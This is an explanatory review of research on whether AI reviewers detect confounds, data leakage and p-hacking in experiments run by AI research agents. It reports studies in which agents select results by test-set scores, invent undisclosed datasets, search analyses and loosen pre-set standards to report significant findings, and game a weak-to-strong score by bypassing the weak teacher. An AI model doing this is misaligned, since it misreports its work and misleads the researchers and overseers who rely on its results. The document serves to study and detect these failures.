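# Can AI reviewers catch confounds in experiments run by AI agents?

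## What is a confound, and how is an AI reviewer tested?

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results with little human help. Most research agents so far work on machine learning itself. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent forms a hypothesis, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In some systems, the agent also reviews the paper. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, used to find faults in a proposal, a paper or a body of research.

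An experiment needs review even when all its code runs. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can implement a method, train the models and report the numbers, and still fail to recognise that the experiment does not support its claim.

### An invented experiment

Suppose a research agent devises a new method for training an image classifier and compares it with a baseline, the standard method it is meant to improve on. Both methods have hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. Searching for good hyperparameter values is called tuning. The agent tries 50 combinations of values for its own method and 5 for the baseline. It keeps the best combination for each and measures accuracy on a test set of images that neither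 model was trained on. The new method scores 84% and the baseline 81%, and the agent reports that its method improves accuracy by three percentage points.

The experiment does not show that. The two sides differ in both the method and the number of tuning runs, and the best of 50 tries will usually beat the best of 5 even when all 55 use the same method. The tuning is a confound, a factor that changes along with the one being tested, so that the result cannot be attributed to either. A table of method against number of tuning runs would have four cells, and the agent's evidence fills two of them.

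| | 5 tuning runs | 50 tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81% | not run |
| New method | not run | 84% |

A control that gives the baseline 50 runs too would show how much of the gain comes from tuning. If the baseline also reaches 84%, tuning explains the whole gain. If it stays at 81%, the gain comes from the method, and if it reaches 83%, the method accounts for one of the three points. An ablation is a rerun with one component removed or held fixed to show what that component contributes. Here, removing the new component from the winning recipe while keeping the 50 runs produces the same well-tuned baseline. If a method has several new parts, each needs its own ablation.

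According to the review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), a fair comparison gives every model the same tuning and computing budget. Giving every model the same settings, however, can be unfair. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. The optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at each step) of about 0.6, while the standard optimizer, AdamW, worked best with about 0.1, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them.

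Repeating the runs with fresh random seeds does not help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the confounded difference. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn to control simulated systems, the choice of hyperparameters caused more variation than the seed in 92% of the cases compared.

A confound much like the one in the invented experiment made new optimizers' advantage over AdamW look much larger than it was. Earlier papers had reported that their optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a baseline recipe that several of these papers had used made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. When they tuned every optimizer equally carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage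 shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

In a second version of the example, both methods get 50 runs, but the agent chooses its own method's settings by their accuracy on the test set. This is data leakage, which means building or choosing a model with information that should have been kept for the final test. The usual safeguard is to choose settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. Leakage inflates the score because each test result is the model's true accuracy plus some luck, so picking the highest result favours lucky runs. If the luck has standard deviation σ, the expected gain from picking the best of K equally good candidates is at most about σ√(2 ln K). For a test set of 1,000 images and an accuracy near 81%, σ is about 1.2 points, so with K = 50 the bound is about 3.5 points, enough to produce the agent's whole result even if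 its method is no better. The real inflation is often smaller. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured about a fifth of the bound in their own system, because candidates scored on the same test examples share most of their luck.

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result as if it were the only one. Suppose an agent tunes the methods equally and doesn't use the test data until the end, but compares the methods on ten datasets and reports only the one on which its own method wins. If the methods are equally good and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of a "significant" win by luck, the chance of at least one such win in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The reported comparison may be flawless in itself, but the paper omits the other nine. An agent that tests many models on the test set and reports the best one commits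 both leakage and p-hacking.

### What a reviewer gets to read

Whether a reviewer can catch a confound depends on what it is given. Some tests supply only a proposal, which is a plan for an experiment that has not been run. If the plan is to tune the new method 50 times and the baseline 5 times, the reviewer can spot the confound before any compute is spent on the runs. Ebadian and colleagues test models on such proposals, using a taxonomy of flaws that lists extra tuning under "unfair comparison". A proposal cannot reveal a fault introduced later, such as a line of code that scores candidates on the wrong data.

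A finished paper contains only what its author chose to report. In the invented experiment, the author could truthfully write "We tuned both methods" without saying how many runs each method got. To count the runs, a reviewer needs the code, the data and the trace as well as the paper. The trace is the full record of what the research agent did, including runs it did not report. In the p-hacking version, the nine missing datasets may appear only in the trace.

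Zhang and Zhao's case shows that a results table can fail to reveal a confound. They built a small program, Orcetra, that automatically searches for a good model for a given dataset, and compared it with two established tools on 513 datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra came first on 57.1% of them. But it checked the clock only before starting a new candidate and never interrupted one that was running, so it used a median of 120 seconds, against 70 and 62 for its competitors. It also chose its models by their test scores. When Zhang and Zhao fixed both defects and repeated part of the comparison, Orcetra's share of wins on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute 4.8 points of the fall to the selection on test data and most of the rest to unequal computing time. The original result's p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ all but rules out chance, but it has no bearing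 on whether one program had more time than the others. A reviewer would have needed the logs to find the overrun and the code to find the test-set selection.

### Where the right answers come from

To score a reviewer, a tester needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which flaws are there. Many testers get this by inserting known flaws into a sound text, then check whether the review mentions them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by altering some sentences and deleting others. One deleted sentence explained how a paper's main measure was calculated.

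Planting flaws lets the tester control their kind and difficulty, and gives an exact list to score against. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, so he made harder ones. Ebadian and colleagues dropped items that a panel of models had already solved. A 70% score on one benchmark is therefore not comparable with 70% on another. Some planted flaws are also not real flaws. Based on human validators' judgments, 86% of the items in *Tampered ML* are valid. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones that researchers, or research agents, make unprompted, which Litvak names as the most important limitation of his test.

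Using errors that authors later admitted avoids that objection. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 errors from 83 papers. Each error had led to a published correction or a retraction, and the original authors had acknowledged it. These errors occurred naturally, but the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed or that the authors didn't concede. Of the 91, 37 are faults in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures, and only 2 concern the setup of an experiment. Confounds are seldom so clear-cut, so a collection of this kind provides almost no evidence about whether reviewers catch them.

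Son and colleagues also excluded errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. Zhang and Abernethy's *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) likewise excluded withdrawn papers whose fault was a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. These exclusions are fair to a reviewer who has only the manuscript, but they remove some of the flaws that matter most in automated experiments.

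Testing on confirmed errors has a further problem, because the list of errors may be incomplete. Son and colleagues count every flag that does not match a listed error as false, and argue from case studies that models rarely find genuine errors outside the list. Two other papers give reason to doubt that this holds in general. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of planted errors, notes that withdrawn papers may contain errors besides the stated reason for withdrawal, and that the notices often do not specify the exact error. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran an AI checker over 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them, and human checkers confirmed 263 of a sample of 316 flags. Most of these mistakes were minor, but a reviewer that correctly reported them would be scored as raising false positives if they were missing from the list.

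One way to test an AI reviewer is to have experts rate the criticisms it makes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether its evidence was sufficient. This method can credit a reviewer for finding a real flaw that nobody had listed beforehand, but it can't count flaws that every reviewer missed. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60%. Judging significance is very important for confounds, because it is often clear that an uncontrolled difference exists and the dispute is over whether it undermines the conclusion.

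### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Recall is the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If a reviewer with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% checks 100 experiments, its precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of those experiments that are confounded.

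| | 20 of 100 confounded | 5 of 100 confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded and flagged | 14 | 3.5 |
| Confounded and missed | 6 | 1.5 |
| Sound but flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| Sound and passed | 72 | 85.5 |
| Precision | 64% | 27% |

The reviewer has the same recall and false-positive rate in both columns, but averaged over many batches, nearly two-thirds of its flags are right in the left column and just over a quarter in the right. With base rate *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For this reviewer, it falls below one half when fewer than one in eight experiments is confounded. When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms can raise precision more than improving recall does. At a base rate of 5%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 27% to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 42%.

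Studies often measure precision and recall on different material. Bianchi and colleagues measured precision (83%) by having humans check their checker's flags, and recall (60%) on 90 errors they had planted. They had also told the checker to ignore experimental design choices, so neither figure applies to confounds. Litvak writes that his own test makes it possible to measure recall but not precision.

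The false-positive rate is the hardest to measure, because it requires a count of sound items, and a free-form review has no natural list of everything it might have wrongly criticised. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) has each reviewer read a copy of every paper with no errors planted in it, which is a useful control. But it defines the false-positive rate as the share of flags on those copies that are false, which is closer to one minus precision than to the share of sound papers that a reviewer would flag.

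Recall means little without the false-positive rate, since a reviewer that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Some models come close to flagging everything. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models whether published articles contained clear errors in research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, answered yes for 97% to 100% of the articles in each of eight journals. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand. Some of the alleged errors were not errors, and others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point. In two articles, the alleged error was plausible but too complex to confirm.

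Two reviewers with nearly the same recall can also differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on a simpler task, telling valid references from fabricated or garbled ones. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1%, but Opus wrongly flagged 15.4% of the valid ones and DeepSeek 70.2%. If 20 references in 1,000 were bad, each model would catch about 18, but an editor would have to check about 170 flagged references from Opus to find them, and about 700 from DeepSeek.

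## What methodological mistakes do research agents make?

Luo and colleagues looked for the mistakes that research agents make unprompted. They tested two open-source systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in experiments designed so that each kind of mistake would leave a measurable sign. In these experiments, The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model several generations older than the best models of late 2026, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents.

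### Tests on a made-up task

A model that has seen a dataset during training can get a high score from memory, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each item is a row of symbols, each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. A rule combines several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The agent has to develop a method that learns from labelled examples to predict which rows the rule accepts. Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how hard every dataset was and what score a perfect method would get.

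One test of how research agents choose benchmarks used 20 datasets of graded difficulty. Each was harder than the one before in a single respect, with a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. The agent had to pick four from a list that showed only a random five-letter name and a "state-of-the-art" score for each dataset. Easier datasets had higher scores, and the order of the list changed from run to run. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, with 47% of its choices coming from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the prompt left out the scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

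Both systems chose their datasets before running any experiment, so neither picked datasets on which its method had already done well. But easy datasets still make a method look better than it is if the reader doesn't know how easy they are. Taking the first four datasets on a shuffled list doesn't favor easy ones, though it leaves the choice of evidence to chance.

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the items in the validation and test sets, and in half of the runs they did the same to the training set. If a method has learned the hidden rule perfectly, its predictions will differ from every flipped label, so it can score only 80% or 70% on the test set. A score well above that suggests that the method had access to the test labels.

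Neither system peeked at the test data in any of its 20 runs. Six of the 40 reported scores still exceeded the ceiling, because the agents had not used the data as given. Agent Laboratory exceeded it once, scoring 71% against a ceiling of 70% in a run that tested on only part of the benchmark. That one-point excess could easily be luck, since the standard deviation of a score on a subset of 500 items would be about two points. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling five times, scoring 80.3%, 97.5% and, in three runs, 100%. In these runs it had either subsampled the data or invented new data. A random subsample of mislabelled data contains about the same share of wrong labels as the full set, so the perfect scores suggest that the system invented datasets with no wrong labels.

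In one further run, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset and scored 66% on it, which was below the ceiling, so the score didn't reveal that the data was made up. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. That is sensible early in a project, but the papers should have disclosed the change of data. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers did, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too. A reviewer with only the paper would assume the score came from the benchmark the user had supplied. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues found that an AI reviewer did much better when it also had the code and logs.

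Luo and colleagues tested whether two agent systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose the accuracy measure that makes their results look better. They used two equally valid measures, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They mislabelled some of the rows with the most shapes or the most colours so that one measure came out lower than the other, then checked which the agent reported. They found no evidence that either system deliberately picked the more flattering measure. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether it was the higher or the lower. When the prompt listed the colour-weighted measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used something else instead,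 such as the training loss.

The clearest fault was in how the systems choose which experiment to report. Both try several candidates and use an internal scoring step to pick the most promising. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the one with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A scoring step that did not use the test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

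| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

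After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score and the best test score about half the time, though it had never chosen that candidate before. Some of the shift is defensible, because a test score far below the validation score can be a sign of a bug, and a careful researcher would hesitate to report such a result. But that doesn't justify reporting the candidate with the worst validation score instead.

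Choosing a method by its test score is also data leakage, but the wrong-label test could not have detected it. With 10,000 test items and a score near 80%, picking the best of 50 equally good methods raises the score by at most about 1.1 points, so a method that starts two points below the ceiling stays below it.

### P-hacking by newer agents

General-purpose coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now also analyse data, and several 2026 studies tested whether they p-hack. Most used social science data, where an analyst can often choose among many outcomes, subgroups and control variables. A result conventionally counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there is no real effect, is 0.05 or less. When there is no real effect, a single test that the analyst fixed in advance therefore gives a false positive about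 one time in twenty.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset covered 2,000 people and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. They told the agent that a team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%.

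If the 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in about 60% of the datasets. An agent could therefore match the Opus figure just by testing each measurement once and reporting the most significant result. Reaching the Luna figure would require more searching, for instance over subgroups and control variables, which the instructions left open. GPT-6-Luna did much the same on real data. When Gunsilius and colleagues replaced the treatment in three published economics studies with a fake one, it reported a significant effect on 97% of 102 datasets.

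Whether this is p-hacking in the full sense depends on what the agents disclosed. The prompt encouraged them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, and most did mention their searches. Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied a correction for multiple testing to nearly all their significant findings, with a median count of more than 300 tests, while Luna did so for 58%. But no agent returned a corrected p-value as its headline result, and the opening of the report gave the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the agent. A reader would usually have to read past the opening to learn about the search.

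Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's classic 1994 study. It compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The agents had to use the same kind of before-and-after comparison and report the "most statistically compelling finding" they could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had added about three employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

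To find out whether the agent had chosen that analysis because of its p-value, they reran it on about 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. For each subset they calculated the p-value that the original analysis would give, then checked whether the agent chose that analysis again. Call the original p-value *p*. Let *a*₁ be the share of reruns in which the agent chose the same analysis when it gave a p-value of *p* or lower, and *a*₀ the share when it gave a higher one. The corrected p-value is

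*p a*₁ / (*p a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀).

If the choice doesn't depend on the result, *a*₁ equals *a*₀ and the p-value doesn't change. Here *a*₁ was 12.6% and *a*₀ was 7.2%, which raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. The p-values the agent reported in the reruns clustered just below 0.05. The agent was also at least twice as likely to use a given measure of employment when that measure produced the most significant result.

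Hardly any of these analyses look wrong when read alone, and an AI reviewer, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound. It may well be right, because each way of measuring employment is defensible and the mistake is choosing between them based on the result.

An agent's own correction doesn't solve the problem either. On the full Card-Krueger data, Sol counted 26 analyses and corrected for all of them, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The correction based on reruns gave 0.053. Sol's count depended on which analyses it chose after seeing the data, and ranged from 6 to 194 across subsets of the data. Standard corrections are valid only if the list of analyses is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes any the agent would have tried if the data had looked different.

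Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting results by p-value on the Card-Krueger data. It was equally likely to choose an analysis whether or not the p-value was favourable. On the full dataset, it declined to lead with the smallest p-value, saying it had looked at about 30 results. It sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data made almost no difference. However, the same model reported false positives on 74% of the simulated trials.

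Other studies also report mixed results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a dataset that 73 teams of human researchers had already used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each with a neutral prompt, then repeated the runs with an instruction to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

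The instruction had little effect on the estimates. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, both within the margin of error. But the instruction had a large effect on Claude Code's verdicts. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 with the instruction, while Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5.

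Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving out the standard for judging the hypothesis. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule it had written down in advance, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to show a significant negative effect. With the instruction, only 2 of 20 did. It openly loosened its standard in only three runs, and in one of them it counted a p-value of 0.10 as support. Telling the agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support, without telling them to look for evidence, changed the verdicts by no more than chance could explain.

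In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues gave the two agents four published political science datasets with little or no effect. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described the search for significant results as a way to report uncertainty, the agents systematically tried alternative analyses. They inflated the estimate more when the study's design left more choices to the analyst.

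Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, asked GPT-5.2-Codex to answer yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. They collected 100 answers on each real dataset and 100 on copies with every column shuffled, which destroys any relationship in the data. They treated a "yes" as well supported only if the answers on the real data averaged reliably above 50 and overlapped little with those on the shuffled data. Six of the 11 datasets failed this test. In five of those, the average answer was below 50, so the agent mostly answered "no", and the danger is that a user who runs it once may get a "yes" by chance. In the sixth, the agent leaned towards "yes" without clearly telling the data from noise. They also observed agents settling on whichever statistical test was most favourable, which is closer to p-hacking.

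### Why the results on p-hacking differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every estimate an agent produced in a run. If an agent calculates 50 estimates honestly but bases its conclusion on the three that support the hypothesis, the pool looks normal and the p-hacking appears only in the verdict. Claude Code's verdicts did change in this study. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one result the agent chose to report, so their method detects this kind of selection. The stable estimates in the first study are therefore compatible with the heavy selection in the second.

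The task matters because an agent can select only from the options it has. Sonnet selected heavily in the simulated trials, which offered 18 measurements and any number of subgroups, but not at all in the Card-Krueger task, which fixed the question and the general method. This fits Asher and colleagues' finding that inflation grows with the analyst's freedom.

Balani and Panda removed that freedom in their own experiment by giving a language model a fixed summary of statistical results. They varied only the instructions, from a neutral request to a demand for the strongest possible positive case. Only 5 of 480 responses presented a result more favourably than the data supported.

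One of their summaries described a confounded comparison, in which an apparent effect disappeared after controlling for response length. None of the model's 120 answers about it drew the wrong conclusion, whatever the instructions. But the summary already included the length check and a flag showing that the effect had failed it, so the model only had to report a confound that someone else had found. Telling an AI reviewer to be as critical as possible can also make it doubt real effects. When told to look only for weaknesses, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses.

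The wording of a request also matters. Asher and colleagues' agents recognised a blunt request for significance as misconduct, but a request for a "compelling" finding, for "defensible" alternatives or for an account of uncertainty sounds like ordinary research. An agent may also select for significance even when the result isn't the one its users would prefer. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna write for a pro-immigration think tank, using the same survey data on immigration and social policy. It tried six outcomes, a search it described in its log as a "breadth check". All six pointed to immigration lowering support, and it led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". In reruns, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was significant as it was overall.

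Differences between models are harder to interpret because they are inconsistent. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code complied with the instruction and Codex largely did not, but on the Card-Krueger data the GPT models selected and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not. In the simulated trials, the stronger model from each company reported fewer false positives than the weaker one, but even the lowest rate was more than ten times the nominal 5%.

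*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to reach correct conclusions from the stability of those conclusions when irrelevant cues change. Newer models have improved on at least one kind of stability. Assigning a political persona shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates, as *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) had reported, but the effect disappeared when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. However, a request for a compelling finding is part of the assignment rather than an irrelevant cue, so an agent that ignores personas can still search for a small p-value when a user asks for something striking.

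### Research with a score to maximise

In machine learning, the temptation is more often a benchmark score than a p-value. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

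(trained strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score).

A value of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days (800 combined hours) devising and testing their own methods and recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. Anthropic cautions that it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most problems in AI alignment lack.

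The comparison with the humans has a confound much like unequal tuning. The agents did more research than the humans, since they had far more working hours and could send every idea to a server for a score. The result shows that $18,000 worth of agent time can beat two people working for a week on this problem, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better ideas and how much from more attempts. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research judgement.

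Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one bypassed the weak teacher and exploited a regularity in the answers. On a coding task, another obtained the correct answers directly instead of having the strong model predict them. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. They would have been hard to spot from the score alone, because a method that doesn't use the teacher can recover as much of the gap as one that does. Anthropic recommends that people inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

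Even a method that doesn't cheat can depend on the models and data used to develop it. The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks, so Anthropic tested the best two on mathematics and coding tasks new to the agents. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Some of what made the top method work therefore carried over to other tasks, and its score of 0.97 was not just the product of repeated scoring on one dataset.

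The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training infrastructure. The agents had worked with two small open models, the larger of which had 4 billion parameters. Anthropic thinks the result may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested a single idea with a simple scoring method. It also says that its agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given, and suggests letting them test their ideas on several of each during the research.

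## Can models tell a sound experiment design from a flawed one?

Some mistakes that research agents make are already visible in an experiment's plan. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian et al., October 2026) is the most direct test yet of whether models recognise confounds. Models see two versions of the same plan, one with a planted flaw, and choose the more methodologically sound one. In benchmarks of errors in whole papers, a model must also find the faulty passage. Here the two versions are almost identical, so the difference is easy to find and the hard part is judging how it affects the experiment.

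### Planting one flaw at a time

The material comes from 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences chose for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. A language model extracted the details of an important experiment from a paper, such as its data, tuning, controls and metrics, and marked anything the paper left out as unspecified. It turned these details into a proposal, then planned a flaw in one part of the method and edited the proposal to introduce it. The median proposal was about 1,050 words long. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words, and none changed as much as 10%.

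In an invented example, an experiment tests how well a network handles new combinations of skills after practising fewer combinations. There are 100 combinations, and the researchers leave 10 out of training in one condition and 50 in another. The original proposal trains the network on 90,000 examples in both conditions. The tampered version gives every remaining combination 1,000 examples, "so that the network learns each one equally well". The network then gets 90,000 examples when 10 combinations are missing and 50,000 when 50 are missing. If it does worse with 50 missing, the cause could be less variety or less data.

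Ebadian and colleagues used automated checks to decide which pairs to keep. The original had to match the paper. The altered detail had to differ from everything described in the paper, because papers often include several variants of an experiment and an edit could reproduce one by accident. The two versions had to differ enough that no single implementation could satisfy both. The flaw had to be detectable from the proposal alone, and the wording could not reveal which version was altered. If a pair failed a check, they tried once to repair it and discarded it if the repair failed.

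They then removed pairs that a panel of models had judged correctly in both orders, which left 1,858. This filter puts the models on the panel at a disadvantage.

Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws into eight types. In 20.5% of the pairs, or about 380, the edit produces a confounded comparison. The real share of confounds is higher, because the taxonomy counts extra tuning as an unfair comparison instead. Two other types are measurement mismatches, where the metric or baseline doesn't fit the claim, and blocked mechanisms, where the edit removes the situation in which the method would be useful, so the experiment can't show whether it works. Another 7.8% of the edits break a condition that a theorem or guarantee needs, and 2.8% introduce data leakage. Because there are only about 50 leakage pairs, a model's accuracy on them has a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points, compared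 with about 4 for confounded comparisons.

Stronger models do better than weaker ones on every type of flaw, including confounded comparisons. Among the best models the pattern is less clear.

### Accuracy in both orders

Each model judged every pair twice, once with the original first and once with the tampered version first. Per-order accuracy is the share of judgements that are right, and random guessing would score 50%. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model picks the original both times, and random guessing would score 25%.

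Claude Opus 5 had a both-orders accuracy of 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs in at least one order. It scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if refusals count as errors. A lab that wants a model to screen every proposal has to judge Fable 5 by the lower figure or send the proposals it refuses to another reviewer.

The newest models that Ebadian and colleagues tested were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1-Sol, which both reported false positives in the simulated employment trials, or the strongest public models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 43%, so accuracy has been rising quickly, and the newer models may well score above 78%.

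Opus 4.6's verdict depended on the order in 47% of the pairs (871), compared with about 14% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The per-order accuracy of Opus 4.6 was about 66%, 23 points above its both-orders accuracy, and the share of pairs a model gets right in exactly one order is twice that gap. It was wrong in both orders on only about 10% of the pairs, so when it gave the same verdict both times, it was right about four times in five.

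When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first. A preference for the first proposal would produce the same pattern, so these correct answers could be luck. To check, Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasoning in the correct order with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of 8,781 such cases, from 19 models, the reasoning both identified the altered detail and correctly explained why it was a flaw. For Opus 4.6, the figure was 92%. Almost any careful comparison of two texts that differ by 20 words will mention the altered detail, so the correct explanation is better evidence that the model recognized the flaw.

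Opus 4.6 could therefore explain a flaw correctly when it read the sound version first, and still choose the flawed version when it read that one first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that reading the flawed version first affects how the model judges the sound one.

The order of the two designs has an effect even on pairs that a model judges correctly in both orders. When the original came second, the Opus models and GPT-5.5 tended to reason for longer and report less confidence. The extra reasoning doesn't fully explain the lower confidence, because these models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair, so its confidence can't help decide which verdicts a person should check.

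### Naming a flaw and then excusing it

Ebadian and colleagues also read the model's reasoning in cases where it chose the tampered version. The model had often noticed the altered detail, and sometimes criticised it, but found a reason to accept it.

In one case, the tampered proposal left certain failures out of the win rate calculation. Such a choice can decide the result of an experiment. If a system wins 48 of 100 contests, loses 32 and fails to complete 20, its win rate is 48% with the failures included and 60% without them. Leaving out the failures is reasonable if they have nothing to do with the system under test, as when a server crashes, but it hides a weakness if the system tends to fail in contests it would have lost.

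The model wrote that the exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original came first, but when the tampered version came first, it wrote that the exclusion dealt with the problem "perfectly" and "isolates the oversight interaction". It had a relevant principle for each verdict, but its judgement about which principle applied changed with the order. The right choice depends on why the failures happen.

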